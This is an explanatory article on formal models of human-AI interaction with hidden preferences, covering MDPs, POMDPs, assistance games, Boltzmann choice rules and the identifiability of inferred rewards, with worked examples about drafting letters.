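# Formal models of human-AI interaction with hidden preferences and observable outputs

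## The parts of the model: what is hidden, what is observed and what changes

Formal models of human–AI interaction describe a person and an AI system that interact over many turns. The system cannot directly observe the person's preferences, and she cannot watch how it does its work. They communicate through what she types, clicks or corrects and what the system shows her in reply. Researchers in machine learning, robotics, human–computer interaction and control theory describe these exchanges with probabilities, which lets them calculate how a system should act for someone whose wishes it has to guess, what she can learn from its replies, and how far she can steer it. The literature calls the system a robot, an agent or a chatbot, among other names, and "assistant" here covers them all.

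A small example illustrates most of the definitions. A person asks an assistant to draft letters, which she wants either brief or detailed, but she never says which. She only reacts to each draft, sometimes with the single word "shorten".

### States, actions and rewards

The simplest model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes it as having four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule and a reward function. The state s contains everything that matters for what happens next, such as the current draft and the conversation so far. The action a is what the assistant does. The transition rule T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′, and the reward function R assigns a number to each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and solving the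 MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward.

A Markov model assumes that once the present state and action are known, the past adds nothing to a prediction of the next state. *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces* (Gori, Nioche and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the strong assumptions that such models make about users. In practice, the modeller has to define the state so that the assumption holds. If a person grows tired of correcting drafts, and her tiredness affects her later replies, then s must include her tiredness. For a chat, the modeller can put the whole transcript into the state. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) achieves the same effect by letting each new reply depend on every earlier reply and input.

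An MDP treats the person as part of the environment, so the transition rule includes her reactions along with things like the weather and the file system. Gori and colleagues point out that if she changes how she reacts as she gets used to the assistant, the transition rule changes over time, and the standard learning methods lose guarantees that depend on a fixed rule.

The reward function raises a different difficulty. Only the person could write it down for the letters, because the value of a long draft depends on what she wants. Models usually handle this by adding a parameter θ, the hidden preference, which fixes how much she values each outcome. The reward becomes R(s, u, a; θ), where u is the person's input. In the drafting case θ takes two values, and the reward might be 1 for a draft of the length she wants and 0 otherwise. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell,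 Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses an office example in which θ can be any value between 0 and 1, and p paperclips and q staples are together worth θp + (1 − θ)q to the person.

Some people doubt that a parameter can represent a preference. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people have short-term wants, practical goals, identities and values all at once, that these can conflict, and that asking about a preference helps to form it. A model can accommodate these layers of preference, because θ can be a long list of numbers with some for each. The effect of asking is a harder problem, because most of the models below assume that θ exists before anyone asks and that asking doesn't change it.

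### What the assistant cannot see

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, adds a set of possible observations and an observation rule O(o | s′, a), which gives the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′. The assistant receives o but never s′. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought techniques for POMDPs from operations research into artificial intelligence. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that conversations commonly have this form, because a language model observes only part of the situation it is acting in. If we treat θ as a part of the state that the assistant never observes, the drafting case is a POMDP, and "shorten" is an observation whose probability depends on θ.

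Under partial observation, the latest observation isn't enough to choose an action, because a reply from five turns ago may still be the best evidence about θ. So the policy has to depend on the whole history of the assistant's observations and actions.

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) shows that helping a person can be a hard problem even when only her goal is hidden. In its hidden-goal MDP, the assistant sees the entire state of the world and every action she takes, but not her goal, such as the folder she is looking for on her computer. The goal stays fixed until the episode ends. The model specifies her policy, which need not be a good one. Even when the world is deterministic, deciding whether the assistant can reach a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory that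 grows polynomially with the problem's size. The proof uses a person whose actions reveal almost nothing about her goal until it is too late to help. Fern and colleagues regard such cases as unlike most real ones.

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) uses a POMDP to describe conversations with language models. The hidden part is the user's "intent", which consists of a task, its details and a record of which details the user has disclosed. On each turn, a simulated user puts the latest change of intent into words, and the language model answers from those words and the conversation so far. The paper distinguishes three kinds of change. A user who adds "I am vegan" to a restaurant request has disclosed something that was already true. If she moves the search from New York to Brooklyn, the intent itself has changed. If she switches from finding a table to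 booking one, the task has changed too.

The researchers put two changes of each kind into a conversation and kept the final question identical to a standard test question so they could score it the usual way. On grade-school mathematics, GPT 5.5 scored 99.0% when it got the question in one piece and 80.5% when the question came through six changes. All nine models tested lost between 16% and 23% of their accuracy on that test. Results in software engineering were mixed. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 86% to 84%, while GPT 5.1 fell from 72% to zero, which the researchers attributed to agents using up their allowance of tool calls. The mathematics result is therefore the cleaner evidence that language models lose track of a hidden state when it changes. However, it comes from scripted users, and an "intent" of this kind is closer to a task description than to what a person values.

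### A second decision-maker

Both models so far treat the person as a fixed part of the environment. A two-player model lets her choose her own policy, and she can take the assistant into account when she does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues name this as their main difference from Fern and colleagues. It matters because a person who knows that the assistant is learning from her may act to teach it. In their game, both players see the state and each other's actions, and both receive the same reward. Only θ is hidden from the assistant.

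*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) adds the remaining part of the model, separate observations for the person and the assistant. The observation rule now gives the joint probability of what each player sees, and each player's policy depends only on that player's own history. For example, the assistant may have read a file that the person has not opened, and she may have looked out of the window. The model is a decentralized POMDP if both players share one reward, and a partially observable stochastic game if their rewards may differ. Gori and colleagues prefer the stochastic game even for helpful assistants, arguing that an assistant might sensibly give more weight to a person's long-term interests than she does in the moment.

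This generality makes the model hard to solve. Finding the best pair of policies in the game of Emmons and colleagues is NEXP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as problems for which even checking a proposed solution can take exponential time. Researchers created most of the simpler models by dropping part of the general one so that they could compute an answer.

Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, describe the same situation in terms of control theory. They combine the world, the person's internal state (her beliefs and intents) and the assistant's internal state (for a chatbot, its encoding of the conversation) into a single state. No single party has access to all three parts.

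### One turn, and a whole interaction

An interaction starts with a first state s₀ and a preference θ drawn at random from a starting distribution P₀. Let hₜ stand for everything the person has seen and done before turn t, and gₜ for everything the assistant has seen and done. Each party's history starts with s₀ if that party can see it, and is empty otherwise. Each turn then runs as follows.

1. The person chooses an input uₜ with probability π(uₜ | hₜ, θ), where π is her policy.
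2. The assistant sees uₜ and chooses an action aₜ with probability σ(aₜ | gₜ, uₜ), where σ is its policy.
3. The state moves to sₜ₊₁ with probability T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, uₜ, aₜ).
4. The observation rule O(xₜ, yₜ | sₜ₊₁, uₜ, aₜ) settles what each party sees: the visible output yₜ for the person, and any further observation xₜ for the assistant.
5. The turn earns a reward R(sₜ, uₜ, aₜ; θ), and both histories grow by one entry.

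In the drafting case, aₜ is everything the assistant does after the instruction "shorten". It might search her old letters, write three versions and discard two. The output yₜ is the one draft on her screen. Other models order the turn differently. For example, the game of Emmons and colleagues also allows players to move at the same time.

The probability of a complete interaction of n turns is the product of these pieces:

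P(θ, all states, inputs, actions and observations) = P₀(s₀, θ) × ∏ₜ π(uₜ | hₜ, θ) · σ(aₜ | gₜ, uₜ) · T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, uₜ, aₜ) · O(xₜ, yₜ | sₜ₊₁, uₜ, aₜ)

where ∏ₜ multiplies over the turns from t = 0 to n − 1.

The reward affects what happens only through the policies that the two parties adopt because of it, and is not itself a factor in the product. θ appears only in the starting distribution and the person's policy. The assistant's only evidence about her preference is therefore her inputs and whatever the first state reveals. Her inputs are evidence only to the extent that a different θ would have made her act differently. Fern and colleagues allow the transition rule to depend on the person's goal, mainly as a convenient way to represent communication, and in that version changes in the state also provide evidence.

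### Belief and Bayes' rule

A belief is a probability distribution over what a party cannot see. Bayes' rule says how to revise it. For an assistant that holds prior probabilities p(θ) and then sees an input u, the new probabilities are

p(θ | u) = p(u | θ) p(θ) / Σ p(u | θ′) p(θ′)

with the sum running over every possible preference θ′. In a POMDP whose state also moves, the assistant first carries its belief b through the transition rule and then reweights it by the observation: b′(s′) is proportional to O(o | s′, a) Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s), summed over the old states s. A belief can stand in for a very long history. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that their game always has a best pair of policies that depend only on the current state and the assistant's belief about θ.

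Suppose that the person wants brief or detailed drafts with prior probability one half each. She replies "shorten" with probability 0.8 if she wants brief drafts and 0.3 if she wants detailed ones. After one "shorten", the probability of "brief" is

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73.

A second "shorten" raises the probability of "brief" to 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.045) ≈ 0.88. Each "shorten" multiplies the odds on "brief" by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, and any other reply multiplies them by 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. One "shorten" followed by one acceptance therefore leaves the probability at 0.43, slightly below where it began.

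This calculation depends on the prior and requires the assistant to know the two reply rates. If the assistant had started at 0.2 for "brief", two such replies would have raised its belief only to 0.64. If people who want detail also say "shorten" 70% of the time, perhaps because first drafts are always too long, two replies raise the belief only from 0.50 to 0.57.

Using 0.8 and 0.3 twice assumes that the second reply does not depend on the second draft, which is doubtful because the second draft should be shorter. If the rates drop to 0.5 and 0.1 after the text has been cut, the second "shorten" is stronger evidence than the first, and the belief reaches 0.93. The calculation also treats θ as fixed. If there is a one-in-ten chance that she switches preference between turns, the belief is 0.85. The calculation also excludes any third preference, such as a wish for long letters with short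 sentences.

The easiest assumption to miss is about why she replies as she does. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) observes that in a two-player model the change in the assistant's belief depends on the person's entire policy, because that policy supplies the probabilities p(u | θ). If she chose to teach the assistant by saying "shorten" whenever she wanted brief drafts and never otherwise, a single "shorten" would be enough for it to know that she wants them. She may also not know θ herself. *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper* describes a model in which a person learns how rewarding each of several actions is by trying them while an assistant watches. Her early choices then reflect her ignorance as much as her tastes.

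### The main families of models

Researchers were applying partially observable models to spoken dialogue systems by 2007, according to *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2012). Present work on assistants builds on the hidden-goal MDPs of Fern and colleagues (2014) and the cooperative game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016). *AssistanceZero* (2025) places both in the tradition of "assistance games", in which a person and an assistant share a reward function that the assistant does not at first know. Carroll and colleagues (2024) let the preference itself change, and Emmons and colleagues (2025) studied cases where the person and the assistant have separate observations. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), studies repeated play in which the assistant sees the person's actions but never the hidden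 state she is responding to. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, fits a reward model to people's judgments of outputs and then trains the assistant to score well on it. Emmons and colleagues regard it as one algorithm for solving assistance games.

| Model | Hidden from the assistant | Hidden from the person | Can the preference change? |
|---|---|---|---|
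| Markov decision process | Nothing in the state | She is part of the environment | No |
| Partially observable MDP | Part of the state | She is part of the environment | Only if it belongs to the state and the transition rule moves it |
| Hidden-goal MDP (Fern and colleagues) | Her goal | She follows a fixed rule that reads the state and the goal | Only between episodes |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues) | θ | Nothing in the state | No |
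| Partially observable assistance game (Emmons and colleagues) | θ and parts of the state | Parts of the state | No |
| Partially observable stochastic game (Gori and colleagues) | Her internal state, parts of the task | The assistant's internal state, parts of the task | Yes, as part of her internal state |
| Evolving-intent conversation (Tack and colleagues) | The user's current intent, except what she has put into words | The user is a script | Yes, on a schedule set in advance |
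| Dynamic-reward MDP (Carroll and colleagues) | The definition has no observation rule | The definition has no observation rule | Yes, and the assistant's actions can change it |
| Dialogue process (Cheng and colleagues) | The model contains no preference | The workings of the generative model | The model contains no preference |

### Inference and control

One of the two questions we can answer with these models is what a party should believe about the things it has not seen, given what it has seen. We answer this inference question by holding every factor in the product fixed and applying Bayes' rule. The assistant infers θ from inputs, which requires the person's policy π. The person uses outputs to infer the state of the world, or what the assistant did out of her sight, which requires knowing something about σ.

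The other question, about control, is which outcomes the person can bring about. To answer it, we hold the assistant's policy, the transition rule and the observation rule fixed, vary her policy and find the range of outputs that results. This doesn't require modeling her preference. Cheng and colleagues' model has no θ because they ask which measured outputs some sequence of prompts could produce, regardless of the user's identity or preference.

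An assistant can learn what a user wants without her being able to get it, and the reverse can also happen. One assistant might correctly become certain that she wants brief letters but be unable to write one of under 300 words, so she cannot get a 100-word letter. Another might follow any word count she types but keep no record of the conversation. She then controls the length completely, but on the hundredth letter the assistant knows no more about her taste than it did on the first.

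In most real systems the two are hard to separate, because an assistant that acts on its belief will answer the same input differently as that belief changes. The assistant might respond to an early "shorten" by trimming a sentence or two. After several such requests, it could take the same word as a request to halve the letter, and a person who wanted only one more small cut would have to ask for it another way.

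## How a hidden preference produces the inputs the assistant sees

The assistant can't learn the probabilities p(u | θ) by watching, because it never observes θ. It has to assume a choice rule, which specifies how likely each input is for each θ. Suppose we swap the two reply rates in the drafting case, perhaps because people who want detail are always trying to cut padding. The same single "shorten" then lowers the probability of "brief" to 0.27 instead of raising it to 0.73.

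### The Boltzmann rule

Most work on learning rewards from people assumes that they usually choose what they value most and make mistakes at random. If a person with preference θ chooses from a set C, and option c is worth V(c; θ) to her, the Boltzmann rule gives

P(c | θ, C) = exp(β V(c; θ)) / Σ exp(β V(c′; θ))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The number β, which is zero or more, fixes how closely her choices follow her values. Take two options worth 1 and 0. At β = 0 she picks each half the time. She picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3. As β grows without limit, she always picks the best option, and each choice becomes a hard constraint. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it as an inequality: the chosen option is worth at least as much as every other option in the set. The assistant can then discard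 any θ that violates it.

In the two-option case, known as the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of choosing the first option are exp(β(V₁ − V₂)). Adding 5 to both values does not change the odds. Options worth 3 and 0 at β = 1 and options worth 1 and 0 at β = 3 both give a 95% chance of choosing the first, so choices alone reveal only the product of β and the gap in value. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, infer β together with the reward for users of assistive robots. They put a prior on each, which limits how far a change in one can offset a change in the other. So far they have tested the method only on simulated users.

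The assumed β also controls how fast the assistant learns. Suppose replying "shorten" is worth 1 to someone who wants brief letters and 0 to someone who wants detail, while accepting the draft is worth 0 to the first person and 1 to the second. If the assistant starts from even odds, two "shorten" replies raise its probability that the person wants brief letters to 0.88 at β = 1 and to 0.998 at β = 3. If the true β is 1 but the assistant assumes 3, it becomes nearly certain after two replies, even though the chance that it is wrong is still about one in eight.

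Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann rule for a person who settles for "good enough". If we know only that her choices fall short of the best by some average amount, the rule is the distribution that assumes the least beyond that, and a larger shortfall means a lower β. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) mentions another derivation, in which finding the best option takes energy, but neither derivation is evidence that people choose this way.

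### Different kinds of input as choices from a set

The formula applies even when the person isn't picking from a menu. Jeon and colleagues apply it to many kinds of feedback by specifying the options she could have chosen and what each option would mean for the assistant's behavior. The second specification is necessary because θ assigns values to behavior, not to sentences or pushes.

| Input | What she is taken to choose from | What her choice stands for |
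|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every course of action she could have shown | The one she showed |
| Pairwise comparison | The two courses of action in front of her | The one she picked |
| Physical correction | Every push she could have given the robot | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly through the corrected point |
| Off switch | Pressing it or leaving it alone | Staying put from then on, or carrying on as planned |
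| Prompt | Every instruction she might have given | A random pick from the courses of action that fit the instruction |
| Praise or punishment | One or the other | What the robot did, or what she had expected it to do |

When a person presses a robot's off switch, that is evidence that the robot's plan was worth less to her than its standing still. Prompts are a little harder to interpret. Suppose an assistant can write letters of 100, 200 or 400 words, and the person can type either "under 150 words" or "under 300 words". A letter of the length she wants is worth 1 and any other is worth 0. The assistant thinks she is equally likely to want 100 or 200 words, and she types "under 300 words". Both lengths fit, so taken literally, the prompt doesn't help the assistant choose between them.

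The Boltzmann rule also accounts for what she didn't type. If she wanted 100 words, "under 150" would have been worth 1 to her and "under 300" only 0.5, because a random pick from the letters that fit would give her 200 words half the time. If she wanted 200 words, "under 150" would have been worth 0 and "under 300" 0.5. At β = 3, her typing "under 300" raises the probability that she wants 200 words from 50% to 82%. Jeon and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to the rational speech acts model, a standard account of how listeners infer what speakers mean beyond their literal words.

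The 82% assumes that she had considered the other prompt. If she didn't realize she could set a limit of 150 words, she had only one option, and her prompt gave no evidence about the length she wanted. Jeon and colleagues list this as a general risk when people aren't shown their options. In a comparison, the person sees both candidates, but a demonstration is assumed to beat every alternative, including ones she never thought of.

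Expressing every kind of feedback in one form lets an assistant combine them as evidence and work out which kind to ask for. In the environments Jeon and colleagues tested, the assistant learned most from demonstrations at the start, while comparisons were better later for fine-tuning.

### Duplicate options

The rule's best-known fault comes from its dependence on the option set. *The physics of (ir)rational choice* (2019) retells the economist Gérard Debreu's classic example. A person likes a Debussy recording slightly more than either of two Beethoven recordings, which differ only in who conducts. Suppose the Debussy has a weight exp(βV) of 3 and each Beethoven has a weight of 2. If the shop has one Beethoven, she buys the Debussy with probability 3/5. If it has both, that probability drops to 3/7, so she is now more likely to buy a Beethoven even though her taste hasn't changed.

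Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested whether people behave like this. They recruited 80 people online to choose a route across a grid, and excluded three who failed an attention test. One group had a good route to the left of an obstacle and an equally good one to the right, and 47.5% of them went left. The other group, of 37 people, had the same left route and three similar routes on the right. From the first group's choices, the Boltzmann rule predicted that 23% of the second group would go left, but 41% did. The researchers' own rule, which gives less weight to routes that have many others like them, predicted that the figure would stay at 47.5%. The result differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the researchers' own. With 37 people, the study can rule out 23% but provides little evidence about whether the true figure is 41% or 47.5%.

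Prompts make the problem worse because the same request can be worded in many ways. If a modeler lists five phrasings of "shorten" and one way to accept the draft, and gives all six the same value, the rule predicts a request for cuts five times out of six. Bobu and colleagues show that the assistant also learns too little from an input with many close substitutes and too much from one with few.

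### Doing the task and teaching it

So far the person has chosen based only on what she values. *Literal or Pedagogic Human* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) calls her a literal human and compares her with a pedagogic human, who chooses what will best teach the assistant. In the paper's example, a robot knows that it may walk on pavement and watches a person to find out whether grass is allowed too. If grass is allowed, a literal person takes each route half the time, while a pedagogic person always crosses the grass to show the robot that it may do so.

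Suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is allowed, then sees her take the pavement. If it assumes she is literal, the probability that grass is allowed falls to one third. If it assumes she is teaching, the probability falls to zero, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. But if she is literal, she chooses at random when both surfaces are allowed, so her choice doesn't justify that certainty.

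Milli and Dragan proved that this is the more expensive mistake. Let H₀ and H₁ be the literal and pedagogic person, let A₀ and A₁ be assistants that respond as well as possible to each of them, and let U be the payoff that person and assistant share. Then

U(H₁, A₁) ≥ U(H₁, A₀) ≥ U(H₀, A₀) ≥ U(H₀, A₁).

The first inequality holds because A₁ is the best response to H₁, the second because teaching works at least as well as not teaching when the assistant is literal, and the third because A₀ is the best response to H₀. Treating a literal person as a teacher therefore ranks last, below treating a teacher as literal. The result holds for any game with a shared payoff, even if the person teaches poorly, as long as her teaching doesn't make a literal assistant do worse.

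They then tried both assistants on demonstrations from an earlier experiment with 60 people. Participants crossed a grid of tiles in three colors to reach a goal worth 10 points. Each color was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, and the assistant had to work out which of the eight possible combinations was true. One condition paid people only for their own points. In the other, they also earned whatever a learner scored after watching them, and these participants tended to visit several safe colors and loop back over them.

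The theorem correctly predicted the order of the two mismatches but not the top of the ranking. Even with people who were trying to teach, the pedagogic assistant was slightly less accurate than the literal one, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. One reason is that not everyone who is asked to teach does so. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the literal group, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pedagogic assistant's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal assistant's hardly changed. The pedagogic assistant was still more accurate in the simulation, so real people must depart from the model in other ways too.

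A better model of the teachers didn't fix this. Milli and Dragan had the pedagogic assistant assume a blend of the two models, which predicted people's moves much more accurately, but the assistant's inferences didn't improve. In a small example they give of how this can happen, one model makes the same nine observations four times as probable as another does, but gives the true hidden values a lower probability (0.125 against 0.148). So predicting what people do well doesn't guarantee inferring what they want. The literal assumption looks like the safer default for an unfamiliar user, though it has a limit in a block-building game, which is covered later in the discussion of corrections.

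### Feedback meant to move the system

Unlike a teacher, who wants the assistant to end up with the right belief, someone who wants a particular result may do better by giving it a wrong one. In *Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization* (Colella, Daee et al., 2020), 21 participants helped an algorithm find the highest point of a curve that only they could see. On each turn, the algorithm asked for the height at one point. A truthful answer could keep it searching around a minor peak, while an exaggerated one could send it elsewhere.

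People exaggerated a good deal, with an average distortion of 19.7 out of the 100 the screen allowed. They reached higher scores, and reached them faster, than the same algorithm did with truthful answers. Most of them had a technical background, and the screen showed them the algorithm's current estimate and its uncertainty. In a small pilot without that display, people were much worse at steering. How well a person can steer an assistant therefore depends partly on how much of its state she can see.

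Katt and Kaski turn this into a choice rule in *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026). They keep the Boltzmann form, but the person now rates each possible input by the belief she expects the assistant to hold after seeing it. The probability of input u is therefore proportional to exp(V(bᵤ; θ)), where bᵤ is that belief. In their simulations, users who understood the assistant's starting belief got better results than they would have by answering truthfully, but those who misunderstood it could do badly.

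Ordinary users of recommendation systems do something similar. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and recruited 750 people, 657 of whom they included in the analysis. They told half the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end. Before the second listening session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and told the rest nothing. Everyone actually heard randomly chosen songs. Participants told about likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those told about listening time. Expecting personal recommendations also changed behavior on almost every measure.

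In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they do this on real platforms. Some ignore songs they enjoy so that the service won't recommend too many similar ones. If the system used a choice rule that left out the user's beliefs about the algorithm, it would infer that the user disliked those songs. *Interactive AI with a Theory of Mind* (2019) calls the alternative an "active" user model, in which the user anticipates the system's next choice. The system's model of the user then has to include the user's model of the system, which makes inference considerably harder.

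### How well the rule predicts people

Under the Boltzmann rule, people make fewer mistakes as the gap between the options widens and the choice gets easier. This prediction has decent support. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) reanalyzes the choices of 221 people who had to judge which of two cages a sample came from. In an older model, people guess at random 38% of the time and otherwise follow Bayes' rule. They would therefore be wrong about 19% of the time even when the answer is obvious. That model fitted the data badly, especially in the easy cases.

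*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports attempts to bring people's comparisons closer to the preference model that a learning algorithm assumes. After the researchers influenced people towards that model, its ranking, with no noise term, matched about 75% of their choices. The Boltzmann rule can treat the other quarter as random error only if most of those choices were between nearly tied options.

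Noise may still be a reasonable simplification. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) compares ordinary utility maximization, which fits subjects' choices imperfectly, with several rules of limited rationality that fit them perfectly. For all but a few subjects, utility maximization generally gave more focused information about what would be good for them. The paper does not settle which description is correct.

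Systematic errors are more serious because more data doesn't average them out. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use the Linda problem, in which most people judge that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Suppose 75% of a chatbot's raters prefer the wrong answer. At β = 1, the fitted reward for the wrong answer is then 1.1 higher than for the right one. Assuming a lower β for everyone makes this gap larger, because noisier raters would need a stronger preference to agree that often.

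Horter and colleagues instead give each comparison its own β. A language model estimates the probability that bias produced the choice, and β falls from near 1 towards 0 as that estimate rises, so choices that are more likely to be biased have less influence on training. The researchers trained models on data in which biased choices outnumbered correct ones by three to one, and these models chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained the usual way. The researchers generated the biased choices themselves, so the experiment tests the method but doesn't show how real raters behave.

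Other failures come from what the rule leaves out:

- **Cycles.** People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes. No set of values can reproduce that pattern.
- **Missing context.** Suppose a person is in a hurry in 60% of her conversations and then values a short answer at 1 and a long one at 0. In the other 40% she needs detail, and a long answer is worth 10 and a short one 0. Long answers are worth more on average, 4 against 0.6, but short answers win 60% of the comparisons if she never errs. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a proof that a model fitted without the context ranks options by how often they win, so it would put short answers first.
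- **Near-ties.** A person may be unable to tell two answers apart. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) shows that forcing her to choose anyway adds errors to the data, and offers a model in which she can decline.
- **Memory.** Someone who has forgotten what she saw earlier can look irrational. *More Than Irrational* (2025) has the assistant infer how quickly her memory fades, so that it can work out what she currently believes.
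- **Learning.** A fixed β describes someone who knows her own values and acts on them imperfectly. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds an estimate of those values that improves as she gains experience.

A language-model assistant could also learn to predict replies directly, without the formula. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) describes assistants that draft an answer, predict the user's next reply, and revise the draft if the predicted reply expresses dissatisfaction. In mathematics, coding and writing tasks, this reduced the input needed from simulated users. Nobody has yet tried the method with real users. Milli and Dragan's nine observations are a reason not to assume that an assistant that predicts users' replies well has also learned what they want.

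## When different preferences fit the same behaviour

Even with unlimited data, an assistant may not be able to learn what a person wants. A preference θ is identifiable if no other preference would have produced the same data. If two preferences assign the same probability to each input in every situation the assistant observes, its relative confidence in them remains what it was in the prior.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat a source of data as a function f that maps each reward function to the data it would generate. The assistant can't tell R₁ from R₂ using that data if f(R₁) = f(R₂). The ambiguity is harmless if the assistant would act the same way under either, so Skalse and colleagues also work out which differences between reward functions matter for a given use.

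### When the assistant knows the choice rule

As we saw, Boltzmann choices reveal only the product of β and the gaps in value, which leaves a constant and a scale undetermined. A chatbot's reward model has a separate free constant for each prompt, because people compare answers to the same prompt, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes. If the model gives 3 to an answer about taxes and 1 to an answer about cooking, we can't conclude that people liked the tax answer more. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the reward becomes unique once we know its value for one reference action.

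*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a more flexible model, in which opinions of each answer have both an average and a standard deviation. Comparisons can't determine these values, because multiplying every average and standard deviation by the same positive number leaves all choice probabilities unchanged. The proposed remedy is to ask raters whether a single answer is above each of two fixed thresholds. For example, if opinions follow a bell curve and 50% of raters put an answer above 1 while 84% put it above 0, the average and standard deviation must both be 1.

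Rewards that arrive over several turns leave more room for ambiguity. Let the discount rate γ be how much a reward counts if it comes one turn later, so that at γ = 0.5 it counts half. Suppose the current draft is either long or short, and on each turn the person presses one button to keep its length or another to change it. Two people might have these rewards:

| Move | Reward for the first person | Reward for the second person |
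|---|---|---|
| A long draft stays long | 0 | 0 |
| A long draft becomes short | 1 | 2 |
| A short draft stays short | 1 | 0 |
| A short draft becomes long | 0 | −2 |

The first person wants short drafts. The second enjoys cutting text and hates padding it. If both plan ahead as well as they can, shortening a long draft is worth 2 to either of them and leaving it long is worth 1. Keeping a short draft is worth 2 to the first person and 0 to the second, while lengthening it is worth 1 to the first and −1 to the second. The better button is always worth exactly 1 more than the other, so at β = 1 each person presses it 73% of the time, and the assistant can't tell them apart.

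The second reward function comes from the first by potential shaping, which replaces R(s, u, s′) with

R(s, u, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ can be any function of the state. Here Φ is 0 for a long draft and 2 for a short one. Each turn subtracts the Φ that the turn before it added. Over a whole interaction only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the person can't affect that.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, explain the ambiguity by counting. (Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring rewards from behavior.) Two buttons in each of two states make four rewards, but her behavior gives only two independent probabilities, one per state. The two numbers left undetermined are the values of Φ in the two states. If Φ is the same in both states, shaping just adds a constant to every reward. Even a constant matters once she can end the conversation, because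 a bonus for every turn gives her a reason to keep going. Skalse and colleagues therefore require Φ to be zero in any state that ends the interaction. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the result to econometrics work from 2002, before machine learning researchers took an interest in it.

How much ambiguity remains depends on the kind of data. For unlimited data from a single environment, Skalse and colleagues found the following.

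| What the assistant sees | What it cannot determine about the reward |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change that leaves the same actions best |
| Boltzmann choices in every state | Potential shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among its possible results |
| Noisy comparisons of whole interactions | Potential shaping with the same Φ in every starting state, and the reward for steps that never occur |
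| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | The reward for impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | At least the scale, and in some environments everything but the order and signs of the rewards for single steps |

An assistant can learn more about a person's preferences from noisy comparisons than from error-free ones. A person who prefers short letters and never errs will always choose the short letter, whether the gap in value is 0.1 or 10. Under the Boltzmann rule, she errs less often when the gap is larger, so the assistant can estimate the gap from the frequency of her errors. It can't do this if her errors follow some other pattern, or if it doesn't see each comparison often enough to measure the frequency.

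An assistant that only needs the best policy for the same environment can use any source in the table except the error-free comparisons. For example, if a person ranks letters of 100, 200 and 400 words in that order, her ranking doesn't determine whether the assistant should write 200 words or use a method that is equally likely to produce 100 or 400.

Using inferred rewards in a new environment is riskier. Suppose a "polish" button improves a draft half the time and garbles it the other half. How often the user presses it reveals only the average reward of the two results, which is the same whether improving is worth 1 and garbling 0, or the reverse. If a new version of the button always improves the draft, pressing it is worth 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Skalse and colleagues proved that when rewards depend on the resulting state in this way, such data can leave an action's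 average reward completely undetermined wherever the new transition rule differs from the old one.

### Data from several environments

Differences between environments can also remove ambiguity. Suppose the two people with the drafts become more patient, so that γ = 0.9. The person who wants short drafts still presses the better button 73% of the time. The person who enjoys cutting now loses little by waiting a turn, so the gap in value between her buttons shrinks to 0.2, and she presses the better one only 55% of the time.

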